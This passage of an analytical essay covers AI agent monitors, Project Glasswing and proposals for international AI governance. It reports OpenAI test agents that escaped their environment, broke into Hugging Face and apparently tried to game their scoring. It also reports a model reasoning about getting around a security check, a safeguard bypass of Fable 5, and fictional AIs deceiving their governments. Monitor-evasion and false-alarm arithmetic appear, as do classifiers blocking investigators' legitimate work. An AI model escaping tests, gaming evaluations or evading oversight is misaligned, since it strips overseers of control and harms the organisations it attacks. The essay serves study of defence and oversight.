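The software part, Nvidia's *OpenShell*, runs each agent in a sandbox and blocks everything the operator has not allowed. A supervisor program outside the agent checks every outgoing request against fixed rules, so the agent cannot persuade it to allow one. The supervisor can let the agent read a database but not change it, and it keeps the real passwords hidden from the agent.

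OpenShell also includes a "policy prover", which uses formal logic to check whether a set of permissions stays within the operator's limits. If it doesn't, the prover can give an example of an action that would exceed them. Among these products, this comes closest to the gatekeeper of guaranteed safe AI, but it has no world model, so it can't prove what the permitted actions would do. For example, it could prove that an agent may delete files in only one folder, but not that the folder holds no backups.

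The hardware part, Sentry, runs on a separate processor. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that in one of Nvidia's server designs this processor sits on the path between the agent and the AI model it uses, so Sentry can monitor the agent without relying on the agent's software. Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent that tries to cross its boundary, but only on supported hardware.

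The operator writes the policies, and people can grant exceptions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a version for Slack in which users approve or reject an agent's requests for more permissions. Another Nvidia design, described in *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories*, requires human approval for every action that changes something. This rule is strict in principle, but it brings back the frequent approval requests that Claude Code users nearly always granted.

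Fixed rules also miss harmful actions that the permissions allow. Before the September release, the security company Trend Micro argued in *What OpenShell Gets Right, What NemoClaw Still Can't Fix* that OpenShell cannot solve trust between agents. A rule that lets two agents message each other does not reveal whether one is misleading the other.

Nvidia has an interest in presenting AI safety as an engineering problem. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that "if it's not an engineering problem, it's not solvable", and Tom's Hardware points out that broad restrictions on AI would probably reduce Nvidia's sales. Monitors may increase them. In *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI*, Bomey and Sabin (2026) quote a market analyst who notes that security models running alongside agents add computing work that did not exist before. Nvidia's interest does not mean that the platform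 does not work, and Anthropic is adding OpenShell to its own service for running agents.

### White Circle and the customer's policy

White Circle, a start-up in Paris, checks what goes into a company's AI models and what comes out. Nolan (2026), in *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue*, reports that White Circle's software can, for example, flag or block a user's request for malware. The company says the software can also catch a customer-service bot that promises a refund it cannot give, or an agent that takes destructive actions.

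On White Circle's website, a customer picks its policies, runs stress tests against them, and turns the results into real-time filters, so people make most of the decisions before the filters run. The available policies cover prompt injection, in which hostile text gives an agent new instructions, but also "tone mismatch" and "inappropriate humour". A business may have good reasons to want the last two, though they have little to do with dangerous AI.

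Denis Shilov, who founded the company, asks why anyone would trust Anthropic to judge the output of its own models. The question is fair, although his investors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. An outside monitor avoids that conflict of interest but has another, because its maker needs to keep the customers whose agents it monitors.

### Ten harmful actions in a million

Even a very accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

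- real alarms: 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10
- false alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only about one alarm in a hundred is real. At two minutes each, checking a day's alarms would take about 34 hours, more than four people can do in eight-hour shifts. Each person would see about 240 alarms a day, two or three of them real. Reviewers learn to stop checking, because someone who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99% of the time.

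A more sensitive monitor would hardly help, because even if it caught all ten harmful actions, it would still raise a thousand false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.001%.

Sending each alarm to the developer using the agent spreads out the work of checking alarms. If 2,000 developers each had an agent that took 500 actions a day, each developer would see a false alarm every two days, which is a small burden. But each would see a real alarm only about every 200 days, after a hundred false ones.

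The monitor can also refuse actions without asking a person, as Watcher can. After a false alarm, the agent then has to find another way to do the task, but nobody has to spend two minutes reviewing it. However, nobody reviews the real alarms either unless someone reads the log, and an agent that has just tried to do something harmful keeps working.

Using two models in sequence reduces false alarms as long as they make different mistakes. If the first sends 6% of a million actions to the second, and the second wrongly blocks 1% of those, 600 false alarms remain. If both misread the same unusual but harmless command, the second model adds little. The system blocks a harmful action only if both models flag it, so each extra stage is another chance to miss it.

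Judging whole sessions reduces false alarms more. The same million actions might make up only 2,000 sessions. If the monitor judged each session once and wrongly flagged 1% of them, there would be about 20 false alarms a day, against 10 real ones if each harmful action fell in a different session. This supports OpenAI's approach, though OpenAI does not make this argument. The gain shrinks if the monitor judges each session many times as it unfolds, but if it waits until the end, the harm has already happened.

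The figure of 10 in a million is illustrative. Bomey and Sabin report that researchers are investigating tens of thousands of problematic AI security incidents, but nobody can turn that count into a rate without the total number of actions. They also report that some security teams are already overwhelmed. Apollo expected this when it launched Watcher. In *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) it wrote that human attention becomes the bottleneck once an organisation runs hundreds of agents.

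### What the published figures measure

Apollo Research gives the most detailed results of any of these makers. It built a test set of 1,965 actions by inserting harmful actions into real coding sessions. Watcher's default version caught 92.9% of the high-severity actions, those with scores from 8 to 10, and blocked none of the harmless ones. This version added 3–5% to the cost of running the agent. A cheaper version caught 88.4% of the high-severity actions.

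Watcher caught every action that scored 9 or 10, so every high-severity action it missed scored 8. On Apollo's scale, an 8 is largely for agents that are plausibly hijacked or deceptive, or that are weakening people's future control over them, for example by starting another agent that nobody monitors. These are some of the most important cases for keeping AI systems under oversight.

The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence that they are rare. When a test of n cases produces no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. Even if all 1,965 actions had been harmless, that would be 0.15%, or 1,500 false alarms in a million actions. Apollo's figure from everyday use is more informative, because Watcher blocks fewer than one action in 1,000 and its false alarms must be below that rate too. But everyday use cannot show how many harmful actions Watcher let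 through, because nobody knows how many there were.

Apollo also chose its models and thresholds to do well on its own tests, which probably inflates the result. Language models did most of the labelling, and their labels were checked against one researcher's scores for more than 100 actions. The 92.9% therefore largely measures how often Watcher agrees with stronger language models about what is dangerous.

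The other companies' figures measure speed or volume and give little evidence of accuracy. Nvidia claims that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds, and White Circle says that it has processed more than a billion requests. All these figures come from the makers. The closest thing to an outside test is a July 2026 pilot, listed in Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*, in which Apollo tested Anthropic's auto mode. However, Apollo worked with Anthropic on the pilot and sells a monitor of its own.

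### When the written reasoning becomes less useful

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor that can read it may learn what an agent intends as well as what it does. For example, OpenAI's long-running model wrote in its reasoning that it was trying to get around a security check.

Models' written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged this about GPT-6 Astra, its strongest public model, when it released the model in September 2026. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, praises OpenAI's statements on the subject but argues that they seem to play down how much monitoring has suffered. It quotes the system card, the safety document published with the model. OpenAI wrote there that, for a release on this scale, the main protection against a misaligned model is the model's own alignment, and that "there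 is no substitute for this". OpenAI sees monitoring mainly as a way to learn how its models misbehave.

Monitor developers disagree about how much of an agent's own account to use. Anthropic's auto mode uses none of it. Apollo found that Watcher performed worse without the agent's messages, but only slightly worse without the output of the agent's tools. If agents' accounts of themselves become less informative, Apollo's approach could suffer more than Anthropic's.

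One principle behind Nvidia's platform is to give an agent more authority when its reasoning is more visible. A company that followed this principle would give Astra less freedom than an older model with more readable reasoning, which would be awkward if the company had bought Astra because it can do more on its own.

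## Frontier models for defenders first: Project Glasswing and the Hugging Face break-in

A monitor protects only against agents whose owners have agreed to use one. Someone who sends an agent to break into other people's computers will leave the monitor off, so the targets need another kind of protection. One answer is to give them the strongest AI model before attackers have anything as good, so that they have time to find and fix flaws in their software.

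The ability to find software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Attackers can act faster, because defenders also have to write a patch and get everybody to install it. If both sides got an equally good model on the same day, attackers would probably be ahead for a while, so the strategy is to give defenders the model first.

Under this strategy the guardian AI searches the defenders' own code for flaws and never examines a hostile agent, so hostile agents later find fewer ways in. ARIA's verified software has the same purpose, but a search, unlike a proof, removes flaws only one at a time.

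### A model that Anthropic would not release

The largest attempt so far began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. A draft announcement leaked before the launch, and Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes a warning from it about coming models whose attacks would "far outpace the efforts of defenders".

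Anthropic kept the model from the public because it had no safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised them up to $100m in usage credits and donated $4m to open-source security groups. The credits only cover use of Anthropic's model, so only the $4m could pay people to check and fix the flaws it found.

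In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the criterion for membership is that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most members, such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Many of them supply power, water, healthcare or communications, or maintain code that governments rely on. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

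The criterion makes sense for a scarce resource, because one repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. It does much less for a small hospital whose weak point is its own badly configured network. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, at most one for every thousand in that estimate.

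Anthropic has since tried to help more defenders without giving them direct access to the model. In August it announced that security companies would build Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, into their products. A customer might receive a list of suggested patches but could not ask the model for anything else. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model. The same announcement offered another $35m for open-source security, again in credits.

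### What it found and what people repaired

Anthropic published its first results in May under the same title, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in about a month. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, where it reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.

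Outside security firms that work with Anthropic checked most of a sample of 1,752 reported flaws from that serious group, and Anthropic checked the rest. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had claimed, which means it overstated the severity of nearly a third of the real ones.

Organisations with no obvious reason to exaggerate the model's skill have also reported strong results. Mozilla found and repaired 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step attacks. Mozilla's result is more useful for judging Glasswing, because its developers had to accept each flaw as real before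 they repaired it.

The evidence for repairs is much weaker. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is a security company's outside count, based on Anthropic's public list of its open-source findings. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, an Italian news report, gives Anthropic's own totals from October.

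| Count | What it covers | Found | Repaired | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May | Serious flaws reported to open-source maintainers | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| Punto Informatico, October | Verified flaws in partners' reports and Anthropic's own scans | about 135,000 | over 9,300 patches | 7% |
| VulnCheck, November | Everything on Anthropic's public list | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |

The last row looks worse than it is because the list includes thousands of unchecked findings. By October Anthropic had verified about 5,500 flaws from its open-source scans, and the 217 repairs are about 4% of that. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presented the 217 as the outcome of the whole project, but the list leaves out partners' repairs to their own code. It probably misses some open-source repairs too, since VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the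 public catalogue of known vulnerabilities to Anthropic.

The October totals rest on 33 reports, and organisations sorted their findings in different ways, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Anthropic expects the true number of vulnerabilities to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That estimate may be right, but outsiders cannot check it. A higher total would also lower the repaired share, unless the missing partners repaired at least as large a share of their vulnerabilities as the others did.

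By all three counts, finding flaws has become much faster than repairing them. Between early September and early November, Anthropic's list grew by 11,813 findings and 15 repairs. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and they were already receiving a flood of worthless AI-written bug reports.

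Companies that own their code did better with a weaker model. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference to these companies repairing their own software, whereas open-source repairs usually have to go through volunteers.

In October, Anthropic began offering open-source projects a scanner that leaves more of the checking to the projects. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, had judged 25 of the 34 published reports about their code by the time VulnCheck counted. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. Results from one project cannot establish a general error rate, and some of the rejected reports may still describe ordinary bugs. But about three-quarters of the reports curl's maintainers judged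 had no security benefit, while Anthropic was claiming that 94% of the findings it had checked were real.

VulnCheck also doubts the danger itself, because attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. But the number could be just as low if the danger is real and defenders repaired the flaws before anyone else found them.

### How long the head start lasts

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the strongest models on cyber tasks. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, so its maker cannot refuse a user or switch the model off. Once such a model matches Mythos Preview, attackers will be able to use that level of capability without anyone's permission.

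Suppose the model finds a flaw two months into its search. Checking and reporting the flaw takes another month, the maintainer needs two weeks to write a patch, and users take two months to install it. The flaw is then fixed for users five and a half months after the search began. If attackers get an equally capable model after seven months, the defenders finish six weeks early, but if attackers get it after four, they have six weeks to use the flaw.

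If open-weight models had taken 4 to 7 months from April 2026 to match Mythos Preview, they would have done so between August and November, when most of the flaws on Anthropic's list were still unfixed. The lag on earlier models might not hold for this one, which may have been an unusually large step. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, that is, between December 2026 and June 2027.

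Time spent choosing defenders also shortens their head start. An organisation that joined in June had two months less than one that joined in April, and with a lag of seven months, a security team admitted in October would have had one month left. The race starts again with every stronger model, so defenders need early access each time.

### The order against Fable 5

Attackers do not need to wait for a model equal to the defenders' if they can bypass the safeguards on a public one. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5 but has much stronger safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5 and block those that look like hacking. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions.

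Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order cited national security but contained no specifics. Anthropic had no quick way to verify anyone's nationality, so it cut off every user.

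The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify vulnerabilities. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, unnamed officials justified the order by saying that the bypass opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5 and that Anthropic had brushed off their concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that the government had given no details in its first call and had only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

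Anthropic's technical answer is more specific. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including one of OpenAI's, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even its small Haiku 4.5. If this is correct, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. But Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a commercial interest in redeploying the model.

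The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also promised government evaluators earlier access to new models and their safeguards. Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Defenders lost access during those weeks along with everybody else. The order covered only the two new models, not Mythos Preview, but Glasswing members could not use Mythos 5. On 26 June the government approved a first set of US organisations to regain access, which GovCon Wire describes as a limited group that operates and defends critical infrastructure. Members in other countries had to wait while Anthropic negotiated for them.

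The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to refuse some requests that are probably benign, to make it harder to slip a dangerous one through. People who investigate attacks work with the kind of material the classifiers are built to stop.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two weeks after Fable 5 returned, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent system took many thousands of actions over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and several company credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that the intruder had altered the public models and datasets on its site.

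AI helped to discover the intrusion. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort real warnings from the daily noise on its systems, and a combination of those warnings exposed the attack. The security team then turned to leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and work out what had happened.

The models' safeguards blocked the work because the analysis involved submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the safeguards did not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face did not name the companies that made the models, but Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's team had tried one from a leading American company. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. The team finished in hours what would usually have taken days, without sending the stolen credentials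 in the records outside the company.

At that point Hugging Face did not know who the attacker was. It supposed that someone had either stripped the safeguards from a commercial model or used an open-weight model that had none. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own, as SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* records. The agents had left the closed environment of a cybersecurity test and entered a real company's systems. No human directed them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026).

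METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated in August. It reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scoring them.

The defenders-first strategy assumes that the chosen defenders will get strong models before attackers do. This assumption fails when the attacker is an agent escaping from an AI company's own test, because the company has its models before anyone else. Early access for Microsoft or the Linux Foundation does not help against a model that its maker is still testing, unless they get that model before the tests begin.

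The case also shows that open-weight models can help defenders, contrary to the usual view. Hugging Face could investigate the attack so quickly only because a capable open-weight model was available to anybody. Such models do shorten the defenders' head start, because attackers can use them as soon as they are good enough. If open-weight models had been two years behind the frontier, Glasswing's members would have had more time, but a company outside the group would have had a much worse tool in an emergency. Hugging Face advised other defenders to vet a model that they can run themselves before they need it, and added that this was no argument against safety measures on commercial models. Advocates of open defence go further and would give strong tools to everyone.

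### Who chooses the defenders

In October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing into a standing programme for approved security professionals. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three levels of access:

- Defense Access covers investigating incidents and analysing malicious software. Security teams, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply.
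- Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. Only organisations can apply.
- Specialized Access has the fewest restrictions. It is for a small number of organisations that test systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks.

Defense Access would have covered the investigation at Hugging Face if the company had applied beforehand. Anthropic aims to answer applications within a few days, but Hugging Face needed its analysis within hours.

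Anthropic tested the access levels by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated attacks, five times each. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. Under Defense Access they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34, about the same success rate as with no safeguards. For attacks like these, only Anthropic's vetting and usage monitoring therefore limit an approved red team. The test did not measure how often the safeguards wrongly interrupt investigators under Defense Access, although such interruptions were the problem at Hugging Face.

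OpenAI is doing something similar with GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber functions. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen those restrictions for approved users through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI therefore decides which defenders get its strongest cyber model. Two months earlier, its own agents broke into a company, and other models then refused to help that company.

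The public debate has moved towards cooperation. On 27 August, six weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, more than 100 companies signed an open letter calling for joint defence against AI-related cyber threats. But companies that agree to share warnings can still depend on one supplier for the model they need to act on those warnings, and that supplier can choose its customers.

So far Anthropic and OpenAI have made that choice, and increasingly the US government has too. Anthropic reviews every applicant for Specialized Access together with the government. An electricity company outside the US that wants to test its grid with the least restricted version of Claude must therefore be reviewed partly by a foreign government. The June order went further. It excluded every foreign defender from two models at once, and the government did not explain its reasons to them. Some authors would go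 further still and deliberately have an alliance of democracies hold the lead in AI.

The selectors may have good reasons for each decision. Anthropic cannot give anyone who asks a model that can find ways to break into banks, and governments have an interest in who uses one. But the selection also determines whose software gets repaired first and who can get help during an attack, and an organisation that fails to qualify cannot appeal to anyone outside the company and the government that turned it down. When Glasswing began, Anthropic wrote that an independent body of private and public organisations might be the ideal home for such work in the medium term. Six months later, it moved the project into its own verification programme.

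## An alliance of democracies or a network of public laboratories

Project Glasswing gave a head start to organisations that one company picked, while two older proposals would give one to groups of countries. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants democracies to hold the lead in AI and use AI to defend one another. Yoshua Bengio, who later founded LawZero, wants many countries to pay for independent laboratories that would build defensive AI, under rules against using it to dominate others.

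### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one". The coalition would secure its supply of chips, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use AI to achieve military superiority, which Amodei called the stick, and offer a share of AI's benefits, the carrot, to countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. Eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off accepting this offer than competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

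The idea also had support outside AI companies. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) called on the United States to work with its allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jason Matheny, two of the four who wrote it, later commented on drafts of Amodei's fullest account of the coalition.

Amodei gave that account in 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Members of his coalition would share chips freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would defend each other "with AI and from adversaries' AI" by sharing intelligence and jointly producing cyberdefences, drones and classified computing capacity. The coalition's AI would therefore be a guardian AI, though its opponents would include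 governments as well as AI systems.

He also added conditions that the 2024 plan had lacked. Members would coordinate their rules on AI's cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he proposes for the United States, such as a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home. Without these conditions, an alliance that only excluded China could still include governments that use AI against their own citizens.

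Amodei's position changed more in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models, whereas the entente had called for scaling quickly. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

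1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

Amodei still wants to keep the American lead, which limits how far the second step can go, because democracies lose a month of lead for every month they wait and China does not. He thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. However, the British estimate is that leading Chinese open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. Tighter chip controls might slow China, but if the gap is similar for AI in general, democracies could not take even one extra year without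 giving up the lead. Most of the slowdown would then depend on the third step.

### Tegmark's reply

Max Tegmark, who had proposed hardware that runs only proved code, attacked the entente proposal within weeks in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). He took its words "scaling quickly" to mean racing to build AGI. If the West races, he argued, China will too, and both will cut corners on safety. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark called this one a suicide race because people are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, and both sides would lose whichever built it first.

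Tegmark would replace the entente with "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for AI as it does for medicines and aircraft, and no company could release an AGI without a quantitative guarantee that people could control it. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such standards without a treaty, because uncontrollable AI would remove both the Chinese Communist Party and the American government from power. The two countries would then share an interest in pressing others to do the same.

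Readers on the forum where he posted the essay accepted much of his case against racing but disputed that it settles what a government should do. One wrote that racing can still make sense for the United States, even with a high risk of losing control, if China will race regardless. A small game shows how. Suppose a government values controlling AGI at 100, a world where nobody builds it at 80, a world where its rival controls it at 20, and loss of control to machines at 0. A country building AGI alone loses control of it with probability 0.4. In a race this rises to 0.5, and if people do keep control, the United States is the winner four times in five. With these invented numbers, the expected values for the United States are:

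| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US holds back** | 80 | 12 |
| **The US races** | 60 | 42 |

Each country does best to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. This is the stag hunt that Dalrymple hoped ARIA's programme would create. If the chance of losing control is 0.95 in every case, which is closer to Tegmark's view, a country that races alone gets 5 instead of 80. A government that believes him has no reason to start a race. But if its rival is already racing, it gets about 4 by joining and 1 by holding back, so its choice makes little difference.

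The argument therefore depends on what leaders believe about the risk and about each other. Tegmark said that Chinese leaders seemed, if anything, more worried about extinction than Western ones. A reader posting as Noosphere89 replied that Tegmark's evidence was fairly weak. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that American companies have promoted the idea of a race for years, partly to avoid regulation and win military contracts, and that this idea may misrepresent China's priorities. Anthropic also has an interest in keeping chips from China, since that holds back its Chinese competitors. None of this shows that China would show restraint, and in 2017 its government adopted the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030.

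Noosphere89 thought the real disagreement was whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Tegmark answered that even someone who considered dictatorship far more likely would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan to control it. He argued that both powers could keep improving AI that they can control and deter each other much as nuclear powers do now.

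Tegmark's alternative also has problems. Some readers objected that if "tool AI" means any AI that people can control, the strategy is just advice to build AI safely. Tegmark replied that companies would have to prove control with numbers, as jet engine makers do. But nobody has produced such a number for a general-purpose agent, and the gatekeeper proposals show how hard that is. Enforcement would be difficult too. One reader expected better algorithms to make dangerous AI possible in small data centres and then on home computers. Governments would then have to inspect ever smaller machines, and a rule for a few large companies would become surveillance of everyone who owns a powerful computer.

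Legal researchers at LawAI argue instead that the closer two rivals are in a race for a powerful military technology, the more sense a truce makes, and that cooperation could help both reach transformative AI at about the same time. That would address the fear that one side will dominate the other, but not Tegmark's concern, since he considers two uncontrollable AIs no better than one.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

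Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, also wanted a group of democracies to cooperate, but against rogue AI, meaning dangerous AI that pursues harmful goals, whether or not a person chose them. He expected regulation to reduce the danger without removing it, because some countries would regulate weakly and some people would ignore the rules. He therefore thought humanity needed a "Plan B". He reasoned that people would need help from AI smarter than themselves to defend against an enemy that was also smarter than them.

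Independent non-profit laboratories in many countries, funded mostly with public money, would develop AI systems solely to defend humanity against rogue AI. The rules would forbid the laboratories to seek military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them, set their safety standards and perhaps pool their computers and some of their funding. It would also work with a body that represents all countries, such as the United Nations, partly to prevent a few rich states from keeping the power to themselves.

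Bengio wanted more than one laboratory because everyone would be in danger if a single democracy controlled the most advanced AI and then stopped being a democracy. Other laboratories at a similar level could keep a balance. They would also help if one laboratory accidentally created a rogue AI, which would then face several good AIs at least as capable as itself. He ruled out companies because investors would push for market share and discourage sharing discoveries. He also warned that governments would be tempted to use the laboratories against other countries or their own opponents, so he wanted the participating democracies to negotiate the funding jointly.

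Bengio defended the choice of democracies partly with a statistical argument. A dictator tends to act on one interpretation of events, while a democracy weighs many, much as a Bayesian weighs every plausible theory. He later based his guardrail on the same principle.

The balance between laboratories works only if they don't all make the same mistake. Bengio wants them to share their progress, which keeps their abilities close. But sharing would also spread a hidden flaw in a training method to every laboratory that used the method, and the rogue AI might face several defenders with the same fault.

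Bengio wants the laboratories to keep many of their defensive methods and any advances in capability confidential, because a rogue AI could read whatever they published. This secrecy would leave voters and outside scientists knowing little about some of the most powerful AI in the world, so they would have to rely on the umbrella organisation to check that nobody was misusing it.

### Who joins, who commands, and what happens after victory

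Amodei's coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and admit other countries as they met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. He wants countries that stay out to be at a disadvantage. Bengio's group would also consist of democracies, but he wants non-members to benefit from the defence too, and he expects some of the group's safety methods to go to every country.

Amodei writes that each nation would keep full authority over its own affairs, but he names no body that would make decisions for the coalition. In practice, the country with the leading companies would have the most say. In June, an American order cut off every foreign national from Anthropic's two newest models, which showed how little an ally can do if the US government changes its mind. Sharing chips would help because allies could train their own models, but an ally that relied on an American company's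 model would still lose access to it after such an order.

Bengio's plan addresses this problem because no member would depend on one country's AI. Its weakness is that every laboratory would be on some country's territory, and that country's government could seize it regardless of the laboratory's statutes. The network could not prevent a seizure, but the other laboratories could make it less useful by having comparable AI.

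Neither Amodei nor Bengio describes how his arrangement would end. Amodei says that if some regimes refuse to join, the coalition will be in a strong position to "contain and outcompete" them. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal lead in models would turn into military domination, and how China would react if the United States obtained an overwhelming lead. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. The mandate of Bengio's network would last as long as the technology does, because somebody could build a rogue AI at any time. He suggests no date or test for reviewing it.

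### Consensus-1

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes rivals that rely entirely on AI to solve the problem of trust between them. In one of its two endings, the race continues and the United States and China each come to rely on a superintelligent AI. The two AIs negotiate a peace treaty for their governments, then together design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding goal is to enforce it. Both countries gradually replace their computers with tamper-evident hardware that runs only Consensus-1, so neither could break the treaty later even if it wanted to.

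This solves the game in the table very well. Neither side has to guess whether the other is secretly racing, because no computer on either side could run a rival AI. The two governments do not have to share values, only to accept the same text. In the scenario, however, both of the original AIs have been deceiving their governments. The AIs design Consensus-1 to serve a compromise between their own goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

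The story is fictional and doesn't show how likely such an outcome is, but its weak point would also exist in reality. The governments couldn't check their own AIs, so they couldn't check what those AIs built together. The treaty is credible because neither side can switch the enforcer off, but this also makes a mistake permanent, as with Goertzel's nanny.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement that would be made before superintelligence exists and would not rely on it. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but people would keep access to today's safe applications. Much of the proposal is about verification, since the parties don't trust each other. The agreement's success depends on the kind of world consensus that ARIA no longer expects to form in time.

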